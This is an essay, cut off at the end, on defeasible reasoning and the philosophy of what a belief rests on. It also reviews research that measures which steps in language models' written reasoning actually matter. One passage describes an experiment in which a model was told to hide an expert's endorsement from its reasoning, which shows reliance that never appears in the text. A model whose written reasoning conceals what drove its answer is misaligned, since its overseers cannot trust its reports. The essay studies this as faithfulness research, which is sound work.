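Even with every warrant written out, much everyday reasoning is defeasible. It supports its conclusion, but unlike in a proof, new information can take that support away. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two kinds of information that do this. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

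The swimming argument can face both kinds of defeater. If the man's sister says he was at the office all day, she gives a reason to think he has not been swimming, which is a rebutting defeater. If a neighbour says he has just stood under a garden hose, that is an undercutting defeater, because it explains the wet suit and the flat hair without ruling out that he swam.

Suppose someone replies that the hose hasn't worked since spring. On Pollock's account, an argument that defeats a defeater reinstates the original conclusion, so it is again reasonable to believe that the man has been swimming. A graph with only support arrows would show the reply as contributing nothing, because nobody would infer from the state of a hose that he swam. But deleting the reply removes the conclusion's support if the neighbour's claim stays in the text, and makes no difference if that claim is deleted too.

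One could try to restore the proof model by adding a premise that no exception applies. The hose remark would then support that premise and get an arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that listing the exceptions is impractical because there are too many and people have not yet encountered or imagined some of them. A catch-all such as "nothing else made him wet" avoids the list, but it is hard to check, and any reassuring remark could count as support for it.

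Pollock instead draws attacks as separate arrows. A rebutting defeater points at the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater points at the inference. Some attacks are mutual. If one reliable visitor says it is raining and another says it is not, Pollock thinks a person with no other information should believe neither. Deleting either report would make it reasonable to believe the other, so a step can matter by preventing a conclusion as well as by supporting one.

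### Extracting the graph automatically

EntailmentBank, a 2021 dataset, was an early attempt to give ordinary language a proof-like structure. Its trees show how simple facts combine, through intermediate conclusions, into the answer to a school science question. The people who built the trees knew what each was supposed to prove. It is harder to start from a finished text and work out which sentences its author meant to rely on.

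Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested language models on this task. They used a small model's solutions to problems from four mathematics collections, including GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For each step, each tested model had to list the earlier steps needed to verify it. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. In the results below, precision is the share of a model's proposed links in the reference labels, and recall is the share of reference links the model found.

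| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6% | 89.3% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3% | 97.6% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify, while an extra one does little harm. Precision matters just as much for finding load-bearing steps, because a single false link can make an unused step look used. About three in ten of GPT-4o's links on MATH were not in the reference labels. Asking GPT-4o about one pair of steps at a time raised its recall on correct GSM8K solutions from 94% to 99% but lowered its precision from 89% to 75%, partly because it marked indirect dependencies as direct ones.

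The links helped models find errors. When GPT-4o checked each step against only the premises it had identified, its average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. It improved most on steps that are sound in themselves but depend on an earlier mistake. In GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, it caught 45% of these steps, compared with 13% when it saw all the preceding text. But the accuracy of the smallest model in the table fell from 60% to 55% on MATH when it used its own links.

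In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2025) have the model list its dependencies as it writes. Each step includes a justification, the earlier steps it uses and a conclusion. They collected 2,894 graphs of correct solutions to easy to moderately difficult problems. They call a graph "logically closed" if it has no idle steps, meaning that every step except the final answer is used by a later step.

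Models reach the right answer far more often than they write a closed solution. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 52.4% of the time, but only 17.0% of its solutions were both right and closed. With extended thinking, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models search for answers instead of deriving them. That probably explains some of the gap, but a solution also fails the test if it contains a single harmless remark, such as step 6 of the bit-count argument.

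These formats also have trouble with redundant support. Mukherjee and colleagues require a step's premises to be a minimal set, meaning that none can be removed. Steps 3 and 5 of the bit-count argument each establish "nineteen", so a labeller following this rule must choose one, and the other then has no arrow to the conclusion. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) also give each step a single minimal set of premises and classify steps that don't reach the answer as "off-path". An independent check of the answer can therefore end up in the same category as a digression.

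### What counts as a step, and who agrees

Other recent systems differ in what they count as a step. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instructs its model not to create separate nodes for purely operational steps, such as calculations. The decimal conversion in step 4 would therefore not get its own node, although it was the turning point of the recorded solution. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to turn GSM8K solutions into graphs of "necessary reasoning statements". These graphs cannot reveal idle steps, because the model was supposed to leave them out.

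*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits the text at words such as "therefore" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters, so "It is even" would not be a separate step. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then labels each pair of steps with a type, such as inference, background or repetition, and a strength from 0 to 10. The types help separate repetition from support. But the labels may be unreliable, because the same model had 51% precision on MATH and labelling pairs lowered GPT-4o's precision.

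*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) asks the model to give every link a confidence score, lower when the text only implies the dependence, and to omit links below 0.3. The scores at least record where the model was unsure.

Liu and colleagues compared the graphs that three recent models extracted from the same MATH solutions. The graphs overlapped closely, with average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.92 and 0.95. But models with similar training may make similar mistakes, so this agreement is better evidence that the method is consistent than that it is correct.

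The evidence from people is more limited. Two members of Mukherjee's team checked 71 of o1-preview's premise labels and disagreed with four, usually because the model had listed too many premises. In Zhang and colleagues' human evaluation, 49 of 50 sampled graphs passed. Both groups reviewed finished labels, which is easier than drawing a graph from scratch, so neither figure measures how often two people working separately would draw the same arrows.

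Agreement is probably lower outside mathematics. In his 1950 textbook, Beardsley diagrammed a passage in which a writer says that propaganda appeals to the crudest feelings and then tells the reader to look at the work of official Nazi painters. He found the logical relation between the statements unclear and proposed an arrow from the second to the first.

### Translating prose into a formal language

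An analyst could translate the text into a formal language such as Lean and let a program trace the dependencies, rather than judge them by eye. Mukherjee and colleagues object that the translation is difficult, and Zhang and colleagues that it takes a lot of expert effort. AI systems that write their own Lean proofs should make translation easier. But a proof checker only confirms that the formal version is valid, and the translator may have made it valid when the original argument was not.

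*Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* gives an example of this. A father hears that a caller will ring again next year and says, "then it is important. Important matters take their time." This is a fallacy, because unimportant matters can take their time too. A careless analyst could make the argument valid by adding the premise "if important matters take their time, then this is important".

A translator's additions can also determine which steps are load-bearing. To formalise the swimming argument, one translator might add "anyone with a wet swimming suit has been swimming", which makes the man's hair irrelevant. Another might add "anyone with a wet swimming suit and flat hair has been swimming", which makes both signs necessary. A program would accept either version and report its dependencies correctly, but neither version matches the original argument, in which each sign gives some support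 on its own.

Mathematical prose has the same problem. If a student omits step 3 of the bit-count argument and goes straight from twenty bits with leading zeros to "nineteen", a helpful translator will supply the missing step. The formal proof will then depend on a step that the student never wrote and may not have known.

As a precaution, the translator can link every formal statement to the sentence it came from. Any premise without a source is then the translator's own, and an analyst can ask whether the author would have accepted it. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps a reference from each claim to its source sentences when it extracts graphs. A statement with a reference can still be unfaithful, since the translator may have made it stronger than its source sentence.

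### The text and the process behind it

Even a perfect graph shows only the support given in the text. The graph of Nadia's message about the museum would have an arrow from "today is Monday" to "the museum is closed", although she had concluded that it was closed from seeing the shutters down.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure this gap in language models. They compared a model's predictions for each token when it could see all the preceding text and when it could see only the problem and the steps that the graph listed as support. The difference shows how much the model relied on earlier steps that the graph left out. For one Qwen model on MATH problems, these steps accounted for about 18% of its total reliance on earlier steps. Some of that may be harmless, since earlier sentences also influence a model's notation and phrasing.

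They then told the model that an expert considered its earlier answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this in its reasoning. The share of the final answer's reliance that fell outside the graph rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 5.5% to 7.7% on a set of questions that require combining several facts. If the model obeyed the instruction, its solution never mentioned the expert's opinion, so an extractor that read only the solution could not include that dependency in the graph.

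## What a thinker's conclusion rests on

People can have good reasons for a belief and still hold it for other reasons. Nadia knew the Monday rule, but she believed the museum was closed because she had seen its shutters down. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, would say she based her belief on the shutters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the basing relation holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. Most epistemologists think a belief is justified only if the person bases it on a good reason.

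### Causes and deviant causes

On the most common account, a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason causes the belief. The reason may have produced the belief, or it may only sustain it. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia, for example, no longer remember how they learned it, so their original reason produced the belief but does not sustain it.

A conclusion does not rest on every belief that helped cause it. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea, scalds their leg and comes to believe that the leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia helped cause the belief about the leg, but it is not a reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Wishful thinking and strong emotions can also produce such chains, and it is hard to say in general what makes a chain deviant.

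Kevin McCain proposes counting only direct causes. The belief about Sylvia affected the belief about the leg through the spill and the pain, so it doesn't count. But this restriction also excludes the early steps of any long inference. Someone who follows the size route of the bit-count argument would base "nineteen" on the range in step 5 but not on the decimal conversion in step 4, although an error in the conversion could make the answer wrong. McCain replies that the conclusion still depends on such a step without being based on it.

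Ru Ye instead requires that the reason cause the belief *because* the person believes that the reason supports it. John Turri requires the causal link to reflect one of the person's habits of thought, such as trusting what one sees or reasoning in a familiar pattern. No such habit leads from seeing Sylvia to having a sore leg.

### The lawyer who believed the cards

Keith Lehrer published a well-known challenge to causal accounts in 1971. A lawyer's client appears to have committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards and comes to believe the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. The lawyer then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the same thing, and sees that the reasoning is good. But the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants one culprit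 for all eight murders, and only faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome that wish.

Lehrer thought the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge. If so, a person can base a belief on a reason that neither produced nor sustains it. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows the client is innocent if the lawyer believes it solely because of the cards.

Marshall Swain tried to keep Lehrer's verdict while still connecting basing to causation. Two causes overdetermine an effect if both are present and each is sufficient, like the two fires that burned down one house. Swain added "pseudo-overdetermination", in which a reason does not cause a belief but would have done so in the right circumstances. To test for this, we suppose that the actual causes were absent but the person still had both the reason and the belief. If the reason would then have caused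 the belief, the person bases the belief on that reason.

To apply Swain's test to the lawyer, we remove the cards but suppose that the lawyer still believes the client is innocent. The wish for a single culprit must then be absent too, because it would have prevented the belief. Without that wish, the reasoning would have caused the belief, so the reasoning passes the test.

Swain's test is too generous because it holds the conclusion fixed, whereas a deletion test lets it change. In a counterexample by Joseph Tolliver, a physics student measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time it takes to swing. She knows that each figure can be calculated from the other. Tolliver argues that if she had believed both figures without measuring the length, the period would have led her to the length. By Swain's test, she therefore bases her belief about the length on the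 period, although she actually calculated the period from the length.

Doxastic accounts drop the causal requirement. On the simplest version, a person bases a belief on a reason by believing that it is a good reason for that belief. This agrees with Lehrer's verdict on the lawyer, but it seems to exclude young children, who can believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. It also counts some beliefs as based on reasons that they are not based on. Suppose Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader says, and the leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but he still does not base his belief that it is raining on his belief in God.

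Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also describes a dispositional account. Roughly, a person bases a belief on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. This applies counterfactual deletion to a person's beliefs. The result can depend on whether the person forgets the reason or rejects it. The physics student would keep her belief about the length if she forgot the period, but she would have to doubt the length if she learned that the period was wrong.

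The table applies the simplest version of each account to the three cases.

| Account | Does the lawyer base innocence on the evidence? | Is seeing Sylvia a basis for "my leg hurts"? | Does the student base the length on the period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | Yes | No |
| Swain's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doxastic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dispositional | No | No | No |

The dispositional account does best here if Goldman is right about the lawyer, but it handles redundant support poorly. A philosopher answering a reader's question on AskPhilosophers (2005) considers a parent who believes that each of two children is left-handed and concludes that at least one is. By a deletion test, the parent bases that conclusion on neither belief, which the philosopher says "seems crazy".

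### No false lemmas

A person can base a true belief on apparently good reasons and still not know it, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. Lehrer later gave a version with cars. Smith has strong evidence that a colleague, Nogot, owns a Ford, and infers that someone in the office owns one. Nogot is only pretending to own one, but another colleague, Havit, does own a Ford without Smith knowing. Smith's conclusion is justified, but it is true only by luck.

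The natural diagnosis is that Smith reasoned from a falsehood. But Michael Clark's 1963 requirement that all of a knower's grounds be true, which became known as "no false lemmas", is too strict. *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* (Montminy 2014) discusses a variant in which Smith also knows that Havit owns a Ford and draws the conclusion from both beliefs. Smith then knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, even though he is wrong about Nogot. Gilbert Harman's 1973 version avoids this problem by excluding only reasoning that "essentially involves false conclusions, intermediate or final", but it needs a test for which falsehoods are essential.

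### Fifty-three people and a hundred handouts

Ted Warfield argued in 2005 that even an essential falsehood can lead to knowledge. Before giving a talk, Warfield counts 53 people in the room and concludes that 100 handouts are enough. There are only 52, because one person changed seats and Warfield counted them twice. The argument from this case makes three claims:

1. Warfield knows that there are enough handouts.
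2. Warfield bases this belief solely on an inference from the belief that 53 people are present.
3. The belief that 53 people are present is false.

Nobody disputes the third claim. Peter Klein accepts all three and tries to explain how Warfield differs from Smith. *Revisiting knowledge from Falsehood* (Rodrigues 2017) sets out Klein's definition of a "useful falsehood" as a justified false belief that supports the conclusion and is essential in causing it. The falsehood must also entail a truth that supports the conclusion, and whatever justifies the falsehood must justify this truth too. In the handout example, the truth could be that there are fewer than 60 people in the room. In another of Klein's examples, a child's parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree, and she infers that there will be presents there. The truth in this case is that someone will put presents under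 the tree.

Klein also requires that no further fact undermine the justification that runs through the truth. If Warfield learned that there are not exactly 53 people, he would still have good reason to think there are fewer than 60. Smith, however, would have no reason to think that anyone in the office has a Ford once he learned that Nogot doesn't have one.

The thinker need not use this true route. Klein calls it "the path not taken" and holds that its existence is enough for the false path to give knowledge. Rodrigues finds this hard to understand. If Warfield believes that there are fewer than 60 people, his false belief is as harmless as Smith's false belief about Nogot when Smith also knows about Havit. If Warfield does not believe it, it is unclear how an unused truth could improve his reasoning. Klein could reply that the truth shows how much room for error the reasoning had, since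 a miscount of a few people would not have changed the conclusion. But then Warfield knows because of that room for error, and the false belief explains only how he reached the conclusion.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann dispute the second claim in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*. On their account, Warfield knows that the count came to 53 and forms two beliefs from it: an explicit belief that there are exactly 53 people and a tacit belief that there are about 53. They say he draws his conclusion from the tacit belief, which is true, and that the explicit belief is a by-product.

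They contrast this with Bill, who looks up Toronto's average low in March, −5°C, to decide whether he needs a winter coat. He converts it to Fahrenheit with the wrong formula, makes several typing errors and gets 18°F, so he concludes that he needs the coat. (The correct figure is 23°F, not 15°F as the paper says, but this does not affect the example.) Without the typing errors, the wrong formula would have given 49°F, and he would have decided against the coat. Bill's false figure does cause his conclusion, and he does not know that he needs the coat.

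Warfield's conclusion, by contrast, would have been the same if the count had come to 40 or 70, but the exact figure may still have had an effect. Suppose a speed camera in a 30 mph zone reads 53 mph when a car is doing 52, and the driver gets a fine. The false reading triggered the fine, even though a correct reading would have triggered one too.

Warfield had anticipated the appeal to a nearby truth. Suppose someone mistakes a toy in the yard for a dog and infers that there is an animal there. A squirrel is hiding behind a bush, so "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is true. The person's false belief entails this truth, yet the person doesn't know that there is an animal in the yard. Ball and Blome-Tillmann reply that the thinker must know the nearby truth and base the conclusion on it, but this person does neither.

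Montminy argues that the first two claims can't both be true, using Warfield's other main example. Ted's watch reads 2:58 pm when it is 2:56, and he infers that he is not late for his 7 pm meeting. If Ted knows that a good watch is seldom far off, he can infer that it is about three o'clock without relying on the exact time, so the second claim is false. If he has no idea how far off the watch might be when it is wrong, learning that it isn't exactly 2:58 would leave him with no reason to trust the watch. He therefore does not know that he is on time, and the first claim is false.

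Schnee's *There Is No Knowledge from Falsehood* gives a more vivid example of the second possibility. Ellie knows that when her watch is wrong, it is usually off by an hour or more. Today it is two minutes slow and reads 6:30, and she concludes that her favourite programme, which runs from six to seven, is on. She is right, but only because the error is unusually small.

These cases make it plausible that Ted needs some knowledge of how far off his watch is likely to be, but they do not show that his conclusion came from the approximate time. Montminy concedes that the exact time may have produced the conclusion, but says that the approximate time sustains it and explains why it is knowledge. In his example, someone believes from the odds alone that they have not won the lottery, and later hearing the result turns that belief into knowledge. Schnee similarly distinguishes the evidence a person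 uses in a conscious inference from the evidence that makes the conclusion knowledge.

Federico Luzzi considers the case where the count is right. If Warfield had correctly counted 53 people, his reasoning would have felt exactly the same. It would be odd if he relied on the exact figure when the count was right, but on an approximate one when somebody changed seats and made it wrong. Those who think the conclusion rests on a nearby truth can reply that Warfield relies on the approximate figure in both cases. But then people's conclusions often don't rest on the premise they cite after measuring something, even when that premise is true.

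In a recent reply, *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, Hofmann and Kohl (2025) avoid appealing to approximate beliefs, partly because it is unclear whether people have them or rely on them. They propose that the thinker infers the conclusion from two known premises: the count came to 53, and counts like this are accurate to within about five. Both premises are about the counting rather than the number of people. But it is also unclear whether people have or rely on beliefs like these, since someone counting a room may never think about a margin of error.

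### Testing whether a falsehood is essential

Klein tests whether a false belief is essential by removing it from the actual causal chain and checking whether any chain to the conclusion remains. Ball and Blome-Tillmann agree that "essential" should have a counterfactual meaning, but they think the handout case fails the test. They imagine that someone who has counted the people in the room fifteen times tells Warfield that there are certainly not 53. Warfield would still believe that there are enough handouts, so they infer that the approximate figure supported this belief all along.

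Warfield's reaction shows that the approximate figure can support the conclusion once the exact one is gone, but not that it did so before. Until then it may have been only a backup, like digit-counting for the student who converted 66666 to decimal. The imagined conversation also does more than remove Warfield's belief in the exact figure, since he hears that belief contradicted and learns of a much more careful count.

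Other counterfactual tests can change too much at once. E. J. Coffman suggested that in cases like Warfield's, there is a truth the thinker could have reasoned from instead, and they would still have known the conclusion. Branden Fitelson replied with a story about a clock tower that has stopped at 2:56. At exactly 2:56, Fitelson looks out of the window for the time, but a passing truck hides the clock. A minute later he checks his watch, which is a minute slow, and infers from "it is exactly 2:56" that he is not late for his meeting at seven. He trusts the watch to be exact and the clock to be right within two minutes, so if he had reasoned from an approximate time, he would have got it from the stopped clock and would not have known his conclusion. Montminy answers that only the support Fitelson has in the actual case matters.

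Redundancy is a problem here too. Suppose Smith falsely believes that Nogot owns a Ford and that a second pretender does, and infers from each belief that someone in the office owns a Ford. Havit, who also works there, does own one, but Smith doesn't know this. If either false belief is removed, the other still leads to the conclusion, so neither is essential by Klein's test. Harman's rule would then fail to exclude a clear case of luck. Richard Feldman's explanation of the case with both Nogot and Havit suggests a repair. Feldman says that Smith knows in that case because one line of reasoning doesn't depend on the falsehood. With two pretenders, every line of reasoning depends on a falsehood, so Smith does not know.

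In *Knowledge, False Belief, and Reductio*, Leonard looks for a case with no nearby truth. A young Euclid falsely believes that there are finitely many primes. He multiplies them all together and adds one. Some prime on his list must divide the result. But it also divides the product, so it must divide their difference, which is one. No prime divides one, so he concludes that there are infinitely many. Leonard counts a belief as essential if it figures in every process that generated the conclusion, and Euclid's false belief does. It also passes Klein's removal test, since Euclid would never have started without it.

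Leonard's case is a good counterexample to the rule as stated, but the false belief did not support Euclid's conclusion. In a Lemmon-style proof, it would be a discharged assumption, so the final line's label would not include it. Both tests count the false belief as essential because it started the reasoning.

### The step that cannot be written down

Some inferential work is not done by any step. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* published in 1895, the Tortoise considers this argument:

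- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to add this as premise C but still does not accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then a similar premise E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

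A and B already entail Z, so C and all the later additions would count as dispensable under a deletion test. The added premises don't help the Tortoise either, because each one needs a principle for applying it. A reasoner must eventually go from the premises to the conclusion without adding another premise. Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something". This supports treating at least some unstated warrants as rules rather than missing premises.

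But not every move from one belief to another is an inference, as the case of Sylvia shows. Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) proposes a "taking condition", on which a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. Rodrigues uses the condition against Klein, arguing that the speaker in the handout case takes only the false count to support the conclusion. If taking has to be conscious, the condition is equally a problem for Ball and Blome-Tillmann, because the approximate belief they appeal to is tacit.

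The main objection is that the condition restarts Carroll's regress. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it is much like Achilles' premise C. The thinker still has to get from that belief to the conclusion, and if that step is another inference, it requires another taking. Treating inference as following a rule seems to lead to the same problem, because the thinker would have to infer that the rule applies and what it requires.

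Wright (2012) considers whether processes below the level of conscious thought could stop the regress. He agrees with Boghossian that they cannot if the taking condition holds, and concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects it, arguing that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily seem to get by inference. In a later paper, Boghossian himself describes quick, effortless inferences in which an adult seems to have no state of taking the premises to support the conclusion.

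*Inferential transitions* defends a weaker form of taking. On this account, rules built into the mind guide a person from one thought to another, and this guidance is enough for implicit taking. Since the rule is not a further belief, the regress does not start. But a test that removes beliefs one at a time will not detect such a rule. Two students may both believe A, B and even C, while only one concludes Z. To find the difference, a teacher would have to give them new premises of the same form and see what each concludes.

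## Deleting and altering steps in a language model's written reasoning

A language model continues a text based on what is already there, so researchers can delete or change a sentence in its written reasoning, run the same model on the edited text, and compare the answers. The model has no memory of the original version, and every trial can start from the same point. With a person, philosophers can only imagine such trials, such as going back to the moment before Warfield's talk and erasing his belief that 53 people are present, and they disagree about how the trials would turn out.

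Editing the text is not quite the same as removing a belief, because the question usually remains in the prompt and the model may be able to infer the deleted statement from it.

### Early tests on whole chains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried four kinds of edit:

- Truncation: cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once.
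- Inserted mistakes: put an error into one step and regenerate everything after it. In their illustration, a calculation of 5! reaches 100 instead of 120.
- Paraphrase: reword the beginning and regenerate the rest.
- Filler: replace all of the reasoning with dots.

If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is cut short or a mistake is added to it, the model may not have relied on that reasoning. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about the work, explains that with a paraphrase, it is a changed answer that is the bad sign, because it suggests that the exact wording mattered. The filler test checks whether written reasoning helps only because a longer text gives the model more computation.

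Lanham and colleagues found that neither extra computation alone nor particular phrasing seemed to explain the benefit of writing out the reasoning. Truncating the reasoning and inserting mistakes into it gave similar results. How much models relied on the reasoning varied a lot between tasks, and larger models relied on it less on most tasks. One likely reason is that more capable models can more often answer without it.

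These tests were run on models from 2023, and each test gives one result for a whole chain. Researchers still use a simpler form of the filler test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. Most newer methods instead edit individual sentences, which is necessary for finding a load-bearing step.

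### Searching for a core

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues call a step important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. They look for a "core", a short subset of a solution's sentences that passes two tests.

The first is sufficiency. The researchers give the model the problem and the subset, add a cue such as "So the answer is", sample five answers, and calculate the share that are correct.

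The second is attainability, which measures how natural the subset is as something the model might write. It uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text:

Attainability = 1 − [PPL(subset) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)]

Attainability is 1 if the subset has the same perplexity as the full chain, and 0 if it has the same perplexity as the correct answer written straight after the problem. If the perplexities are 2 for the full chain, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for the subset, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8. A subset must score at least 0.8 on both tests.

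Before searching, the researchers discard problems that the model can usually solve without reasoning. They also remove every step that states the answer or is sufficient on its own, because a step such as "So the answer is −21" would otherwise count as a core by itself. Finally, they keep only the shortest opening part of the chain that passes both tests, which removes later checks and alternative routes.

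Removing answer-stating steps can also remove real inferences. Step 3 of the bit-count argument would be removed because a model shown "one zero drops, leaving nineteen" will answer nineteen, but step 3 is also where the leading zero gets dropped. On HARP, one of the study's two collections of mathematics problems, only about a third of the three DeepSeek models' chains that had passed the earlier filters still led to the correct answer after the removal. The results below therefore describe a selected group of solutions.

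The search is greedy. The researchers first use the model's internal gradients to estimate how strongly each step influences later ones, and drop steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer. They then try deleting the remaining steps one at a time, weakest first, and make a deletion permanent if the subset still passes both tests. This resembles the deletion algorithm for minimal supports, except that they return a step to the queue if its deletion fails, since a model may do better without it after another step is removed.

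For comparison, the researchers deleted steps in random order and in an order that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose from the text alone. The table gives the core's average size as a share of the opening stretch, with the range over five models.

| Order of deletion | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| By internal influence | 23.0–28.1% | 18.0–30.8% |
| Random | 24.1–32.1% | 21.8–33.4% |
| By Gemini's ranking | 31.7–41.4% | 31.4–42.5% |

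For OLMo 3 on MATH-500, solutions averaged 170 sentences, and the core came to roughly eleven. But the advantage over random deletion is small, and for the same model on HARP random deletion found the smaller core. (Whether text or activations predict importance better is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The differences between the rows also show that a solution can have more than one core. Each search continues until no further single deletion passes, so if two deletion orders leave sets of different sizes, those sets are different cores. A sentence outside one core may belong to another. The 18% to 31% is therefore an estimate of how little text is enough, and the other 69% to 82% may still have contributed.

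### Altering numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, change a step instead of removing it. They add a small random number, between −3 and 3, to each number in the sentence, and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too:

- Necessity effect = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)
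- Sufficiency effect = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is half the sum of their absolute values. A low score marks a step as "decorative".

The second measurement is meant to detect redundant support. Zhao and colleagues call a step an "and" step if it works only together with the steps before it, so altering it changes the answer. An "or" step, such as a check, could produce the answer without the earlier steps, so a test of necessity alone would miss it.

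The bit-count argument shows how far this helps. Suppose a reader answers "nineteen" only if the text so far contains a complete, unaltered route. Step 3 scores 0.5, because altering it breaks the digit route when steps 1 and 2 are intact. All the other steps score 0. Steps 1 and 2 do so because the reader has to answer immediately after the step being tested, before step 3 uses them. Steps 4 and 5 do so because the digit route backs them up in the intact text, and in the altered text neither has an intact partner. The score can detect a single step that backs up the rest, but it can miss a backup route that takes two steps.

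Zhao and colleagues found that most steps scored close to zero. In one DeepSeek model's solutions to AIME problems, the average was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Later steps scored higher on average, as one would expect if the method tests early steps before the model has used them. On MATH, about 35% of steps from Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B.

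They also deleted low-scoring steps together, which is a better test of redundancy because the deleted steps can no longer back one another up. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps, while deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly. Training a smaller Nemotron model on solutions pruned in this way shortened its answers without lowering its accuracy. (Zhao and colleagues put the reduction on MATH at 66%, but their figures, 732 tokens before and 488 after, make it a third.)

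### Replacing a step and continuing

Pearl's theory of causation also includes a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that an effect would occur with a cause and would not occur without it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply it to single steps. Let S be the original chain and S′ a chain with the same beginning, a replacement for the step under test, and a newly generated continuation. Then

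PNS = P(S gives the correct answer and S′ does not).

If the original chain always gives the correct answer, this simplifies to 1 − P(S′ gives the correct answer). The researchers estimate it by generating k continuations and having a second model, V, judge each one for coherence and sound logic as well as for its answer:

PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) Σ V(S′)

If seven of ten continuations get full marks and the other three get none, the step's PNS is 0.3. The algorithm goes through the chain in order and drops steps whose PNS is below a threshold.

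A model can write a deleted step again. If someone deletes the decimal conversion from the recorded bit-count solution, the model may begin its continuation by converting 66666 to decimal. The answer then stays the same, and the step appears unnecessary even though both solutions rely on it. Yu and colleagues guard against this by requiring the replacement and the new continuation to differ in meaning from the original step and everything after it.

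That rule also affects redundant support. When the algorithm tests step 3 of the bit-count argument, the continuation may not repeat step 3, and it may not use the size route either, because steps 4 and 5 come later in the original. The model would need a third route, so step 3 will probably look necessary. When the algorithm tests step 4, steps 1 to 3 are still present and give nineteen, so step 4 looks unnecessary. The method would keep the digit route and drop the size route only because of their order. Zhao and colleagues make the related criticism that the method measures only necessity in an intact context, because it always leaves the earlier steps unchanged.

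Pruning greatly shortened solutions to easier problems. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the base model, the average MATH-500 solution fell from 50.3 steps to 11.0, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3%. In one of the DeepSeek tests on AIME, the average fell only from 120.3 steps to 96.9, and accuracy stayed at 25%. The algorithm takes the correct answer as an input, so the accuracy gains don't show that pruning would help on a problem whose answer isn't known.

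### Effects on every later step

A step can matter to the answer by way of the steps that follow it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a method called AttriCoT that estimates the effect of each part of the text on every later part. It divides the problem into units x₁ to x_S and the model's output into units y₁ to y_T, usually sentences. It then uses a structural causal model, the kind of system of equations on which Halpern and Pearl's definition relies:

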